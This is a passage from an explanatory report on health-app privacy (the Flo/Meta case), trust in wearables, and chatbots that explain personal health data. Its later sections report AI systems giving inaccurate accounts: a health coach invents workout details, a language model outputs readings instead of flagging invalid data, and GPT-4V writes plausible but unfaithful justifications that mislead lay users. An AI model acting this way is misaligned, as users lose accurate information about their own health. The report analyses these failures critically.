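Leaving out the date of the last period protected users less than it seems, because the date can be worked out from the cycle day. If the app reported day 16 on 20 March, the period had started on 5 March. A company could still have truthfully said that it did not share the dates users entered.

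The data Meta received included Flo's estimate. Ryan's participants talked about the data that apps collect from them, but an app's conclusions about a user can be just as private, so a complete answer to "which data?" would have to include those conclusions too.

Several participants wanted to know whether companies sold their data. Asking this could also have failed to reveal what happened, because the court described data passing through an analytics tool, not a sale. P114 worried about the dark web and P127 about the black market, but the recipients named in the FTC's complaint included Google, which P127 had given as an example of a reliable company. P130 expected companies to use the data for advertising, which was closer to the evidence about Meta.

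The class action covers entries from November 2016 to February 2019, so it can't show what Flo or other apps share today.

### The verdict and the settlements

Google and the analytics firm Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it, on 31 July 2025. *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a summary by the users' law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow, reports that the jury found Meta liable the next day, after about three hours of deliberation. The jurors agreed unanimously that Meta had broken a California law against eavesdropping on or recording confidential communications without consent.

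| Company | Outcome as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Flo | $8 million settlement |
| Google | $48 million settlement |
| Flurry | $3.5 million settlement |
| Meta | Jury verdict against it in August 2025; in August 2026 it still faced a possible $6 billion in damages |

Flo and Google settled but denied the allegations, The Record reports. Meta called the claims against it "simply false" and said that its terms prohibit developers from sending it health data, according to the HIPAA Journal. In September 2025, Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025) reported that Meta was preparing an appeal.

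The users asked for $5,000 from Meta for each member of the California class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). Their lawyer told the court that there might be 1.6 million claimants, which would bring the total to $8 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). The lower figure of $6 billion comes from Dinzeo and Swift's *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (2026).

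The settlements are much smaller, totaling $59.5 million. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) reports roughly 12 million class members. That is about $5 each before legal fees, although those who filed a claim should get more because many people never do. On 29 October 2026, Donato said he would give the settlements final approval but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. P114 had complained that companies profit from users' data while the users receive nothing. A few dollars several years later barely changes that, but damages as large as those sought from Meta could make companies more careful.

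People who assume that the law protects a period app's records as it does a doctor's may be mistaken. The users in the trial had sued Flo under California's medical confidentiality law. Donato saw "an insurmountable problem" with this claim, because the evidence did not meet the law's definitions of a patient, a health care provider or medical information. Flo settled before the jury could decide the question.

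The case partly supports the participants who felt powerless. Flo's users could not skip the survey or see where their answers went, and the privacy policy would not have warned them. But the data sharing was avoidable, because Flo chose to put Facebook's code in its app. A regulator and a jury later held companies accountable for it.

### Period apps after the abortion ruling

The US Supreme Court issued its abortion ruling in June 2022, shortly before these interviews. Three participants (P097, P114 and P115) said that data from period trackers would be especially risky to share. P114 had read advice to delete these apps. This participant feared that a company might sell its records or give them to the government, and that someone who sought an abortion could then be arrested.

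The concern may be more common than three in 21, because the interviews covered health apps in general and six of the participants were men. But Ryan and colleagues interviewed people in the weeks when the ruling and the advice to delete apps were still recent news, so fewer people might give such answers today.

How much a period tracker could reveal depends on what the user enters. A long gap between logged periods is weak evidence of a pregnancy, because users often forget to log and some have irregular cycles. Explicit entries reveal far more. Later versions of Flo in the court case let new users choose "I'm pregnant" and asked which week they were in. If someone entered week 7 in May and went back to tracking periods in June, the record would suggest that the pregnancy had ended, but it wouldn't show whether through abortion or miscarriage, and a mistaken suspicion could still lead to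 an investigation.

A company that asks for consent before sharing data with marketing firms may still have to obey a court order to hand over its records. If records are stored only on the user's phone, as Kaya's description promised, the company has nothing to hand over, but investigators could still search the phone. Deleting an app may not help if the company keeps a copy of the data. Users with P114's concern therefore need to know where the company stores their records, whether it can link those records to a name, and how to have them erased.

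Even people who know about these risks may not question an app's data collection. P114, who described the danger in the most detail, would not question it if a therapist had recommended the app.

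## Wearables worn for months: how trust changes with use

Many of the young adults Ryan and colleagues interviewed judged an app's result by whether it seemed reasonable. People who wear a health device for months can also compare hundreds of readings with how they felt, and they notice when the device disconnects or shows nothing. But they still can't see whether the sensor had good contact with the skin or how much data went missing. In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this difference between what users can inspect and what they need to know an "observability gap".

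### How 31 older people judged their devices

Meng and colleagues interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76, each in person for about 45 minutes to an hour. All had used a health wearable for at least four months, and their health problems included heart disease, diabetes and poor sleep. More than half lived in rural areas, and 16 had no more than primary schooling, so they differ greatly from the students and designers in many other studies. The researchers did not test any devices, so participants' statements about accuracy are their own judgements.

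Before buying, participants judged devices by price and brand. P6 chose a device that cost over 300 yuan instead of one that cost over 70, although the screens looked similar, because the cheap one seemed "more like a toy". P13 didn't dare use little-known brands. Price and brand are sensible guides when buyers have nothing better, since a well-known company has a reputation to lose. But a higher price may reflect a better screen or more advertising rather than a better sensor.

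Once they had a device, participants looked for signs that it was working. P2 found an earlier device that showed only a heart rate "empty" and suspected that the data were made up. P2 couldn't explain the curves on the newer one but felt that it was analysing a lot. P21 trusted a device whose numbers changed after a few steps, and suspected that slower ones "weren't calculating at all". The words "AI sleep analysis" made a device seem more advanced to P5.

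Fast updates can in fact mean less accurate numbers. A device can reduce random error by averaging several readings before it displays a result:

typical error of the average = typical error of one reading / √(number of readings).

If single heart rate readings are typically off by 8 beats a minute and their errors are independent, an average of 16 readings is typically off by only 2. But averaging also makes the displayed number respond more slowly when the wearer gets up and walks, so a device that didn't average would look better by P21's test.

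Participants also treated discomfort and breakdowns as evidence about the whole device. P7 did not fully trust data from a device that kept disconnecting, which is reasonable because a lost connection can mean lost data. P14 thought a tight fit meant a device was badly made, but a tight strap may keep the sensor in better contact with the skin. P10 was willing to give up some comfort for more sensitive sensors.

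### The body as a measuring instrument

With longer use, participants developed rules for comparing readings with how their bodies felt. P16 ignored a poor sleep result when they felt fine but believed it when they felt tired. P22 trusted a high reading after exercise, when their heart was pounding, but found high readings at other times "a bit exaggerated".

Agreement of this kind can easily arise by chance. Suppose someone feels tired on three days in ten, and a watch reports poor sleep on three days in ten at random. The two will agree on

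0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58,

or 58% of days. If the wearer looks at the watch before deciding how they feel, they may agree more often still, since false sleep feedback can make people feel tired.

Ignoring a sleep reading that doesn't match how a person feels matters little. But P22 tended to dismiss unexpectedly high heart rate readings when feeling fine, and those may be the readings most worth following up.

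One participant, P4, thought a device was accurate during running but sometimes gave strange readings when P4 was sitting. This may be because running raises the heart rate so much that a reading can be off by 15 beats per minute and still seem plausible, while the same error is obvious at rest. Movement is a common source of error in wrist sensors, so P4 may have trusted the less accurate readings.

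The interviewers asked participants to compare readings with how their bodies felt, which probably made this test more prominent. Meng and colleagues do not list family, doctors or other instruments among the main kinds of evidence, although many participants had chronic illnesses and might have been expected to use them.

### Trust that narrows

Meng and colleagues call the result conditional trust, meaning that people believe a device for some purposes or in some situations. A reputable device could lose credibility after it repeatedly lagged. Some participants still liked a detailed display but gave the device's advice less weight after it contradicted what they felt in their bodies. P2, P21 and P24 compared their current device with a less convincing one they had used before, and P14 had a tight device and no longer wanted to wear it.

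Participants seem to have trusted a device only in situations where it had appeared to work. The study describes nobody who lost trust in a device and later regained it. Trusting a device selectively lets people keep using it despite its flaws, but they have to work out its limits by themselves.

Meng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that devices display signal quality, how long the user has worn them and when an estimate is uncertain. Such warnings would help someone like P4, but people who take every fault as a sign of poor quality might prefer a device that does not show weak readings.

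### Stress scores and the theory of the fast heart

*Data Engagement Reconsidered* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2021) examines stress scores, which are harder to compare with a bodily feeling. The team interviewed 17 people in China, aged 21 to 39 and all but one of them men, for about 40 minutes each. They had used watches or bracelets with automatic stress tracking for between two weeks and a year, and most wore Huawei or Honor models. Only two had bought the device mainly to track stress, and most discovered the feature afterwards. One participant, P17, agreed to be interviewed because he wanted to find out how the stress tracking worked, so the study may have attracted people who were unusually puzzled by their scores.

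Huawei's devices displayed a score from 1 to 99 every half hour, with 30 to 59 labelled normal and 80 or more labelled high. They calculated it from heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress. This is different from heart rate. Four intervals of exactly one second give a heart rate of 60 beats a minute and no variability. Intervals of 0.96, 1.04, 0.98 and 1.02 seconds also give 60 beats a minute, but neighbouring intervals differ by 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 seconds. One common measure of variability takes the root mean square of these differences:

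√((0.08² + 0.06² + 0.04²) / 3) = 0.062 seconds.

Only P12 knew about this, from articles he had found online. P3 and P7 assumed that a faster heartbeat meant a higher stress score, and P1 wondered whether the watch measured blood pressure through the skin. The heart rate theory was a good guess, since stress does speed up the heart. But P5 noticed that his stress score was normal during exercise, when his heart rate was high. Another user gave up the theory after the score stayed low during a very active afternoon.

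These observations were a weaker test than they seemed, because the devices measured stress only when the wearer was still, and Huawei's devices updated the score only every half hour. The normal score P5 saw may have dated from before he started exercising. He was right to reject the theory, but he might have seen the same score even if it had been true.

The same rule produced gaps in the data. P12's score usually disappeared between 11 a.m. and noon and then came back. Despite his reading, he found this strange until the interviewers explained that he had been moving. A note on the screen that the watch could not measure stress during movement would have explained the gaps to him, and might have shown P5 that his score was out of date.

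### What people did with scores they couldn't explain

P2's stress score stayed high even when he was singing karaoke with friends. He had filled in a stress questionnaire when he started using the watch, and he suspected his answers had been too pessimistic. He reset it and answered more positively. His scores fell a little but still seemed too high to him, and he remained confused.

This is the clearest attempt in either study to repair trust in a device. Even if it had worked, P2 would have learned only that he could make the score resemble his feelings by changing his answers. A cycle-tracker user interviewed by Zhou and colleagues similarly edited her period dates until the predictions fitted her mood.

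Other users decided that the score was wrong. P13 lost his temper but saw a stress score of only "medium". P6 worried about his mortgage and wondered why the watch didn't count that. Ding and colleagues attribute such mismatches to users thinking of stress as a feeling of pressure, while the devices measured a bodily reaction. When the interviewers told P1 that digestion puts a burden on the body, he accepted this as the reason his score rose after lunch. P12 asked coworkers why his watch showed medium stress when he felt relaxed, and they blamed his morning coffee.

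These explanations are plausible, but they can fit almost any score, so they give no reason to trust it. For example, someone could use them to attribute a relaxed person's high score to strain on the body and a worried person's low score to a calm body. P1 first thought his score was inaccurate, and he may have been right, given the doubts about how well consumer watches measure stress.

Most participants soon lost interest in their stress scores. P2 checked his at least ten times a day at first but only twice a day after two months, and Ding and colleagues found a similar decline in everyone except P12. Participants were too busy to look when they were most stressed, and the devices did not alert them. P4 often realised that he had been stressed only once it was over, and P12 never received a reminder, even when his Garmin score was above 80. Newer watches may be better at alerting wearers.

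The score could influence people who didn't believe it. P13 had called it inaccurate, but he felt the watch was monitoring him every day and tried harder to keep his temper.

### Readings that another instrument can check

| Reading | What the wearer can compare it with | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | A counted pulse or a chest strap | At least one measurement is wrong |
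| Heart rhythm | A medical recording made at the same time | A doctor can examine both recordings |
| Stress score | The wearer's own feeling of stress | The score may be wrong, or the body may be reacting without the wearer feeling it |

People with heart disease often make such comparisons. Rush, Seaton and colleagues held six online focus groups in June and July 2025 with 30 patients aged 63 to 85 from clinics in western Canada (*Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*). All had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and can come and go, sometimes without symptoms. About two thirds used a wearable or heart monitor.

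During a long episode, one patient took their own pulse to make sure the smartwatch was working. Another questioned a watch when its readings differed from those of hospital monitors. A third owned both a Fitbit and a KardiaMobile, a small device that records the heart's electrical activity. When their readings differed, the patient preferred the Fitbit because "my condition looks worse" on the KardiaMobile, so having a second device was little help as a check.

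A wearable can detect something that a medical instrument misses. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, Karregat, Vooijs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people with palpitations who had worn a smartwatch and a Holter monitor, the portable recorder doctors use, at the same time, so the recordings could be compared directly. One patient's smartwatch detected an episode that the Holter monitor had missed, and their doctor accepted the finding.

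Users can often live with an error that stays the same. In Dritsa and Houben (2025), in *The Data-Expectation Gap*, a review of earlier research found that people tolerated consistent inaccuracies but cared more about accuracy when their health was at stake. If a watch always adds 5 beats to the heart rate, the error cancels out when the wearer compares two days:

(72 + 5) − (65 + 5) = 7.

A constant error in a device's readings does not cancel out when the wearer compares a reading with a fixed limit. One of the Canadian patients slowed down on long runs when their heart rate went over 140 or 150 beats per minute. If the device read 10 beats too low, the patient's heart rate would already be 150 when it showed 140. This patient used a chest strap for this purpose, as did two others.

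Stress scores may also be more useful for comparisons over time. Ding and colleagues report that changes in the score often matched changes in how stressed participants felt, even when the level of the score didn't match their feelings. But if the level drifts, as it may have when P2 retook the questionnaire, the wearer has no independent measurement to check it against.

### Remembering months of use

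Meng and colleagues interviewed each person once, after months of use, and Ding and colleagues did much the same, although they kept in touch with some participants. People can describe afterwards which events changed their minds and why. P2's account of retaking the questionnaire, for example, is specific enough to be useful. But neither team measured participants' trust at the start, and someone who is now disappointed may wrongly remember having had doubts all along.

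Studies of long-term users can also miss people who gave up early. Imagine that 100 people buy a watch, of whom 40 trust it and 60 don't. Nobody changes their mind, but half of the doubters stop wearing it within four months. Of the 70 people left, 57% trust the watch, so trust appears to have grown with use. Meng and colleagues required four months' experience, so they could have missed people who quit sooner. A study of long-term users might not have included someone Dritsa and Houben mention, who bought a heart rate monitor to manage anxiety and stopped using it after hearing that it was inaccurate.

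Memories of a device's benefits can be unreliable too. *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables* (Nolasco, Vargo and Kise, 2025) discusses people who wore an Oura ring, a sleep tracker, for a year. The wearers said the ring had improved their sleep and habits, but its data showed no improvement in sleep. Nolasco and colleagues suspect that the wearers wanted the ring to work, though they acknowledge that the ring may have missed real changes in habits. There was no comparison group, so the wearers' sleep might also have got worse without the ring.

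To track how trust changes, researchers would have to question the same people every few weeks, including those who stop using their device, and compare their answers with the device data. In *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues, 2026), eight heart patients aged 64 to 82, in Britain, Austria and Sweden, kept a diary for seven days before their interviews and sent in screenshots. These records gave the interviewers recent events to ask about, but a week is too short to show trust growing or declining.

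### Reassurance and bodily doubt in heart patients

Heart patients have more reason than most people to wonder whether a sensation is a warning. In *Rethinking lived experience in chronic illness*, Keys, Marshall and colleagues (2025) call this uncertainty "bodily doubt". They interviewed 29 adults with atrial fibrillation who tracked themselves with consumer devices. Participants had come to rely partly on a "digitised heart" rather than their own awareness of their bodies. This helped some decide when to take medication they kept for episodes, and it strengthened their position in discussions with doctors. The devices could relieve bodily doubt but could also worsen it, particularly when they did not adapt as the disease progressed.

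One patient in the study by Rush and colleagues woke most mornings feeling that an episode had started, and took a smartwatch reading as proof that it hadn't. Believing the watch is sensible if it is accurate and the feeling is wrong most mornings, though it may look like dependence. Another patient's heart rate could reach 150 or 200 without his noticing, so he couldn't rely on how he felt. Others needed their devices less over time. One had learned to recognise when their heart felt like "a bouncing tennis ball" and took a recording only then.

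The greater danger is that a reading reassures someone about a problem it can't rule out. A woman in the study by Dai and colleagues became breathless, saw that her blood oxygen was still high and decided to sit down and relax. Her reading may have been accurate, but normal oxygen does not rule out a heart problem. A Canadian patient with severe symptoms never went to an emergency department because their watch was reassuring. Rush and colleagues treat this as avoiding unnecessary visits, but they had no medical assessment of whether the visits were unnecessary. Another patient went to hospital within two hours of a device confirming an episode, but it had stopped by the time they arrived.

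Doctors could sometimes resolve doubts that a device had raised. When one of Dai's participants kept exceeding the pulse limit she had been given in rehabilitation, a cardiologist told her not to worry if she felt well, since she had run for years. Another brought printed blood pressure readings to a consultation, and the doctor changed her medication. The stress-watch users had no comparable expert, apart from P12's colleagues. A warning without an explanation can just be upsetting. One heart patient complained that his app, in parts, "just tells me that there's something wrong with me".

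Data from a larger group of patients suggest that such worries are common but do not show that devices cause them. Patient Care Online's *Individuals with Atrial Fibrillation Who Use Wearable Devices Report Heightened Symptom Monitoring* describes a comparison of 172 patients, 83 of whom used wearables. Wearable users monitored their symptoms more and were more preoccupied with them (p = 0.03). According to Healio's *In patients with AF, those with wearables use health care resources more* (2024), they also used more health care, and a fifth reported anxiety. The researchers matched the groups on recorded characteristics, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to buy a wearable. The greater use of health care also seems to conflict with the accounts of avoided hospital visits, though both could be true if devices keep some patients at home but lead a larger number to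 see a doctor.

Some patients cut back for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One had become "a bit obsessive about data" without knowing how to interpret it, and now checked only their blood pressure from time to time. Another had monitored their blood pressure faithfully for two years, stopped during the pandemic and never resumed regular checks. This patient could feel an episode coming and calm down, and was glad not to worry about it. But a patient who checks only when symptoms arise will miss episodes that cause none.

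## Conversational AI that interprets personal health data

A heart patient whom Dai and colleagues interviewed complained that parts of his app showed only that something was wrong. A chatbot with access to the same data could answer his follow-up questions. In MindScope, the stress app, students got a fixed explanation after each prediction, whereas people using a chatbot can ask for an explanation when they want one, dispute it or ask for a simpler version. But the chatbot's answer may sound right and yet be unrelated to how the app calculated its prediction.

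### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the calculation really did. Suppose a ring calculates a sleep score from two ratings out of 100, one for how long the wearer slept and one for how still they lay:

score = 0.5 × 90 (duration) + 0.5 × 40 (stillness) = 65.

If the wearer asks a chatbot why the score was low, and the chatbot has only their bedtime and hours of sleep, it may answer that they went to bed too late. This could be good advice about sleep, but it doesn't explain the score, because the formula doesn't include bedtime. Follow-up questions won't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the chatbot still doesn't have the formula and can easily produce more reasons why late bedtimes are bad.

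OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* warns that an app's own measures, such as a sleep score, may not reach ChatGPT or may be calculated differently there. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their ring's sleep score may therefore get an explanation of different data.

The ring's maker could solve this by giving the chatbot both ratings and letting it rerun the calculation. If the wearer then asked what an earlier bedtime would have changed, the chatbot could answer that the score would still be 65 as long as duration and stillness stayed the same. Rerunning the calculation also works for a neural network, which has no short formula to show the user but can produce a new result from altered data.

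### What ChatGPT and Google's coach do with the data

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate health area in ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Only a limited group had access, and more than 70% of their health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI therefore began letting free and paying US users draw on their connected data in any conversation, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Watches and rings from companies such as Garmin, Oura and WHOOP can send data to ChatGPT through Apple Health.

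OpenAI promises not to use the connected data, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any data that appeared in a conversation stay there until the user deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can also save lasting memories from conversations about health, though not directly from the synced records, so a diagnosis discussed in a chat could presumably be saved.

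The default permission has changed since the launch. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected health data unless the user chose to always allow it. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. OpenAI lists this as broader than "Allow read actions", so new users are probably no longer asked each time. The young adults whom Ryan and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which data an app used, and a default like this makes it easier to lose track of that.

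Google's competing product, Health Coach, uses its Gemini models and launched in May 2026 for subscribers paying $9.99 a month, according to EMARKETER's *Google injects Gemini AI coach into revamped health app*. The coach can read users' sleep, activity, workouts and goals. Google says it does not use health and wellness data for Google Ads, but human reviewers may read some conversations to improve and troubleshoot the feature, according to its help page. Bhatia (2026) complained in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* that the AI remembered too much and gave users too little control over their data. *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (Persaud, 2026) notes that subscribers can turn the coach off.

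Some users have caught the coach describing things their device could not have measured. TechRadar's *‘All of these states are made up’* quotes a Fitbit Inspire owner whose workout summary included an analysis of exercise form. The owner knew the device "just does not have the capability" to do this. Such complaints come from people who noticed, so they don't show how often the coach makes things up. An invented detail about something the device does measure, such as a restless hour at 3 a.m., would be much harder to catch.

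### KRIYA and the invented day

In *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when an AI companion offers possible reasons for their data instead of telling them whether they met a goal. Between late November 2025 and early January 2026, they interviewed 18 US college students over Zoom for an hour each. They recruited the students through their university's Reddit forum and included some who had never used a health app.

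KRIYA was a prototype with made-up step and sleep data and scripted replies, so nobody talked to a live AI about their own data. Each student chose one of four invented days, such as a rainy day with a long meeting or a stressful day after poor sleep. They then worked through the prototype's features:

- In a chat, they asked about steps, sleep and changes from day to day.
- The Morning Forecast estimated how the day would go from sleep, schedule and weather. Students chose a "Comfort Zone", a realistic range of steps, instead of a single target.
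- The Evening Debrief compared the day with that range. It displayed a "Surprise Score" for the size of the difference and suggested possible reasons.
- What-If Planning gave the probability of staying within the range the next day and showed how a small change, such as a walk after class, might affect it.

Students liked getting reasons. One student (P2) found the data pattern uninteresting but valued the reasoning, because "it actually tells me why it underperformed". Another (P8) said it helped to hear that some things are unplanned and that missing a goal for a couple of days is fine.

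Some students were more willing to trust KRIYA because it stated its uncertainty. P11 didn't mind if it was sometimes wrong, provided it said "this is just a guess". Zhu and colleagues conclude that trust depended less on accuracy than on openness about uncertainty. However, they name only P11 and P13 as saying that this openness increased their trust, and no one saw a version that sounded certain. A wrong guess also had no consequences for the students, because the day it described was invented.

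If a chatbot adds the same caveat to every answer, users may trust it more without being any better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Students also judged explanations by whether they matched their own lives. P6 said one explanation "actually made sense with what my day looked like", because P6 had spent most of the day in meetings. But the students had picked the invented day they related to most, so a match was likely. The match would have been more impressive if KRIYA had used P6's own data to identify meetings as the reason.

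Claims that went beyond the evidence had the opposite effect. P9 said it started to "feel weird" when KRIYA asked about things P9 had given it no information about. P5 worried about errors in the underlying data, because a wrong step count would give "a whole wrong picture of what's happening" however good the explanation was. P13 found some of the reasons too generic and wanted to add others. Letting users add reasons could correct the explanation, but it could also produce one that only repeats what they already believed.

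Some participants found the probabilities burdensome. P1 asked about a 30% figure, "where are those percentages coming from?" A chatbot can't faithfully name the data and calculation behind the figure unless the app supplies them. Users can't easily check such a figure themselves. An app might give a 30% chance of staying within the range on each of ten days when the true chance is 50%. The user would still stay within the range on three days or fewer about 17% of the time, which would seem to confirm the app's figure.

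One participant, P8, thought there was "a lot going on" and wanted to click once and be done. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting people choose between a quick check and a longer conversation. Most people would probably choose the quick check on most days, so the first sentence of an explanation may matter more than anything they could learn by asking more questions.

### Guardian Angel on WhatsApp

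In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues tested a live system with people's own data. Guardian Angel, a screenless wristband made from parts that cost about $13, sends readings through a phone to a chatbot on WhatsApp, which most people in the intended markets already use. Users can type or speak in their own language, ask for graphs and schedule reminders.

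The language model estimates the readings as well as explaining them. The band records light signals from the skin, movement and temperature in four-second bursts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the raw numbers with an instruction to return the heart rate and blood oxygen "you think it represents". Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the model arrives at its answers. When a user asks about a high reading, the chatbot can discuss what a high heart rate might mean, but it has no record of why the model produced that number.

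Ahsan and colleagues tested the method on recordings from 22 healthy people, with these results:

| Measure | Standard open-source methods | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with a heart rate and oxygen reading | 70% | 100% |
| Average error in heart rate (beats a minute) | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| Average error in blood oxygen (percentage points) | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Correct choice between sitting, walking and running | 33% | 38% |

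The language model did better on every measure, but the standard methods were easy to beat. An error of 12 beats a minute is close to the 15 someone would get by miscounting one beat in four seconds. Guessing among three activities would be right about a third of the time if they were equally common. Healthy people's blood oxygen varies so little that always answering 97% might do about as well as the model.

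The model's perfect coverage is also less reassuring than it sounds. It was instructed to answer "N/A" if the data were invalid, but it returned a number for every segment, including those that the standard method rejected as too noisy. Gaps may undermine users' trust, as Ahsan and colleagues argue, but at least users can see from them that the band has no good reading.

The errors may also be inconsistent. The researchers ran the model at a setting that makes its output fairly random, so it could produce two different heart rates from the same four seconds. Unlike a constant error, independent errors don't cancel out when a wearer compares two readings. If each reading is typically off by 12 beats a minute, the difference between them is typically off by about 17 (12 × √2).

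### Four days with twenty students

Twenty university students in Pakistan, aged 19 to 29, used Guardian Angel for 96 hours each. The team had only five bands, so the students took turns. They wore the band for an average of 7.3 hours a day, or about 580 hours in total, although the paper reports 1,920 "participant-hours". The system sent 4,006 of the 4,644 logged messages, including about 25 summaries per student per day. Each student sent about eight messages a day. The chatbot also suggested 22 follow-up questions to the average student, who used only 12% of them.

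| Self-rating, from 1 to 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.25 | 3.80 |
| Understanding of health data | 3.05 | 3.60 |
| Access to health data | 2.15 | 4.00 |
| Awareness of heart rate | 2.15 | 3.85 |
| Taking action on their health | 2.90 | 3.00 |

The paper describes the gains in understanding as significant but reports no statistical test. Whether the rise of 0.55 points could be chance depends on how closely each student's two answers were related. With a correlation of r between them, the uncertainty of the average change is

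standard error = √(1.00² + 1.19² − 2r × 1.00 × 1.19) / √20,

where 1.00 and 1.19 are the standard deviations before and after. If r is 0, the standard error is 0.35 and the rise is 1.6 times as large, which could easily be chance. If r is 0.5, the rise is 2.2 times the standard error, just enough to count as significant. The same calculation makes the rise in trust somewhat firmer.

Even a significant rise wouldn't show that the chatbot caused it. The students had just received a new gadget from university researchers and may have given more favourable answers to please them. Four days is also too short for the novelty to wear off or for students to notice many errors, whereas the older wearable users whom Meng and colleagues interviewed had owned their devices for months. The researchers could have tested what the explanations contributed by sending a second group the same readings without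 them. They also asked students how well they thought they understood their data, but didn't test that understanding with questions about what a reading meant. Ahsan and colleagues call the study exploratory and plan a second one with 60 people of different ages and levels of literacy.

Whether more trust is good depends on how accurate the readings are. P9 had always gone with "my gut feeling" but now used the data to decide what to work on. P13 told the interviewers that "my judgment is quite wrong" and described being shocked when the sensors showed a high heart rate. People are often poor judges of their own heart rate, so P13 may have been right to believe the band. But nobody compared the readings with a second device during the four days, and with errors like those in the benchmark, a surprising reading could easily have been wrong.

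One participant, P4, said knowing their heart rate helped them "link it with blood glucose" and then take steps. The band doesn't measure glucose, and heart rate is a poor guide to it. P4 may have had another source of glucose readings, but the remark suggests that a conversation about one measurement can lead users to conclusions about another.

### When a fluent explanation supports a wrong answer

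The largest test of AI-written explanations covered here concerned skin images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people in the study trusted the explanations whether they were right or wrong, while clinicians were not misled. The primary paper supports the claim about lay people better than the claim about clinicians.

For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 lay people in spring 2024 to judge whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 images, of which an AI model trained for the task classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw the model's answer and confidence level, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

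A different model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. It received the first model's diagnosis and had to justify it, so its text couldn't reflect how the first model had reached the diagnosis. When the first model misdiagnosed one harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless irregular moles can be asymmetric too.

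| What people saw with the diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The drop was significantly larger with written explanations than with confidence only (p = 0.035). When the AI was right, lay people relied on the written explanations even if dermatologists had rated them poor. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V's first output, although DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) calls the explanations "intentionally low quality".

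Written explanations still gave lay people the largest average improvement, because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of correct AI diagnoses, then

average change = 13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p).

When ten of the AI's 12 predictions are correct, this is a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for confidence only. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear at 61% accuracy. MindScope's predictions were right about 64% of the time, so persuasive explanations in an app with similar accuracy would do almost as much harm as good.

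The average also combines different results for harmless moles and melanoma. Across all versions, accuracy rose by about 11 points for harmless moles but only about 1 point for melanoma, which appeared in half the images. The AI therefore mostly helped people avoid false alarms and did little to help them catch cancer, which is the more important task.

### Why the physicians looked harder to mislead

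Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task than the lay people had, which was to name skin diseases in their own words. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong AI diagnoses barely reduced their accuracy. Expertise may partly explain this, but their accuracy also had much less room to fall than that of the lay people, who were right 70% of the time without help.

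To make a fairer comparison, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was also correct. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Without seeing the AI's answers, a person who gets 11.5% of cases right would miss two in a row 78% of the time (0.885²). Students who know less than physicians would look more deferential for that reason alone.

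Physicians improved by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with only the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), although news reports said physicians did best without explanations. Written explanations helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy, but made lay people worse at this when the AI was wrong.

Explanations can also make physicians more accurate. In a study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), physicians' accuracy on radiology cases was 7.2% higher when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.040). The results of the two studies may differ because an expert has more places to spot an error in a sequence of steps than in a short justification of a finished diagnosis. Both studies tested particular models and formats, so neither shows how people would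 respond to a current chatbot they can question.

Xu suggests in Zewe's article that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible even if the comparison between the groups is weak. It also supports asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer. When the AI's answer came first, the share of lay people who were deferential was about 8 percentage points higher, but this difference was not significant, and final accuracy was about the same in either order.

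### Patients who know their own condition

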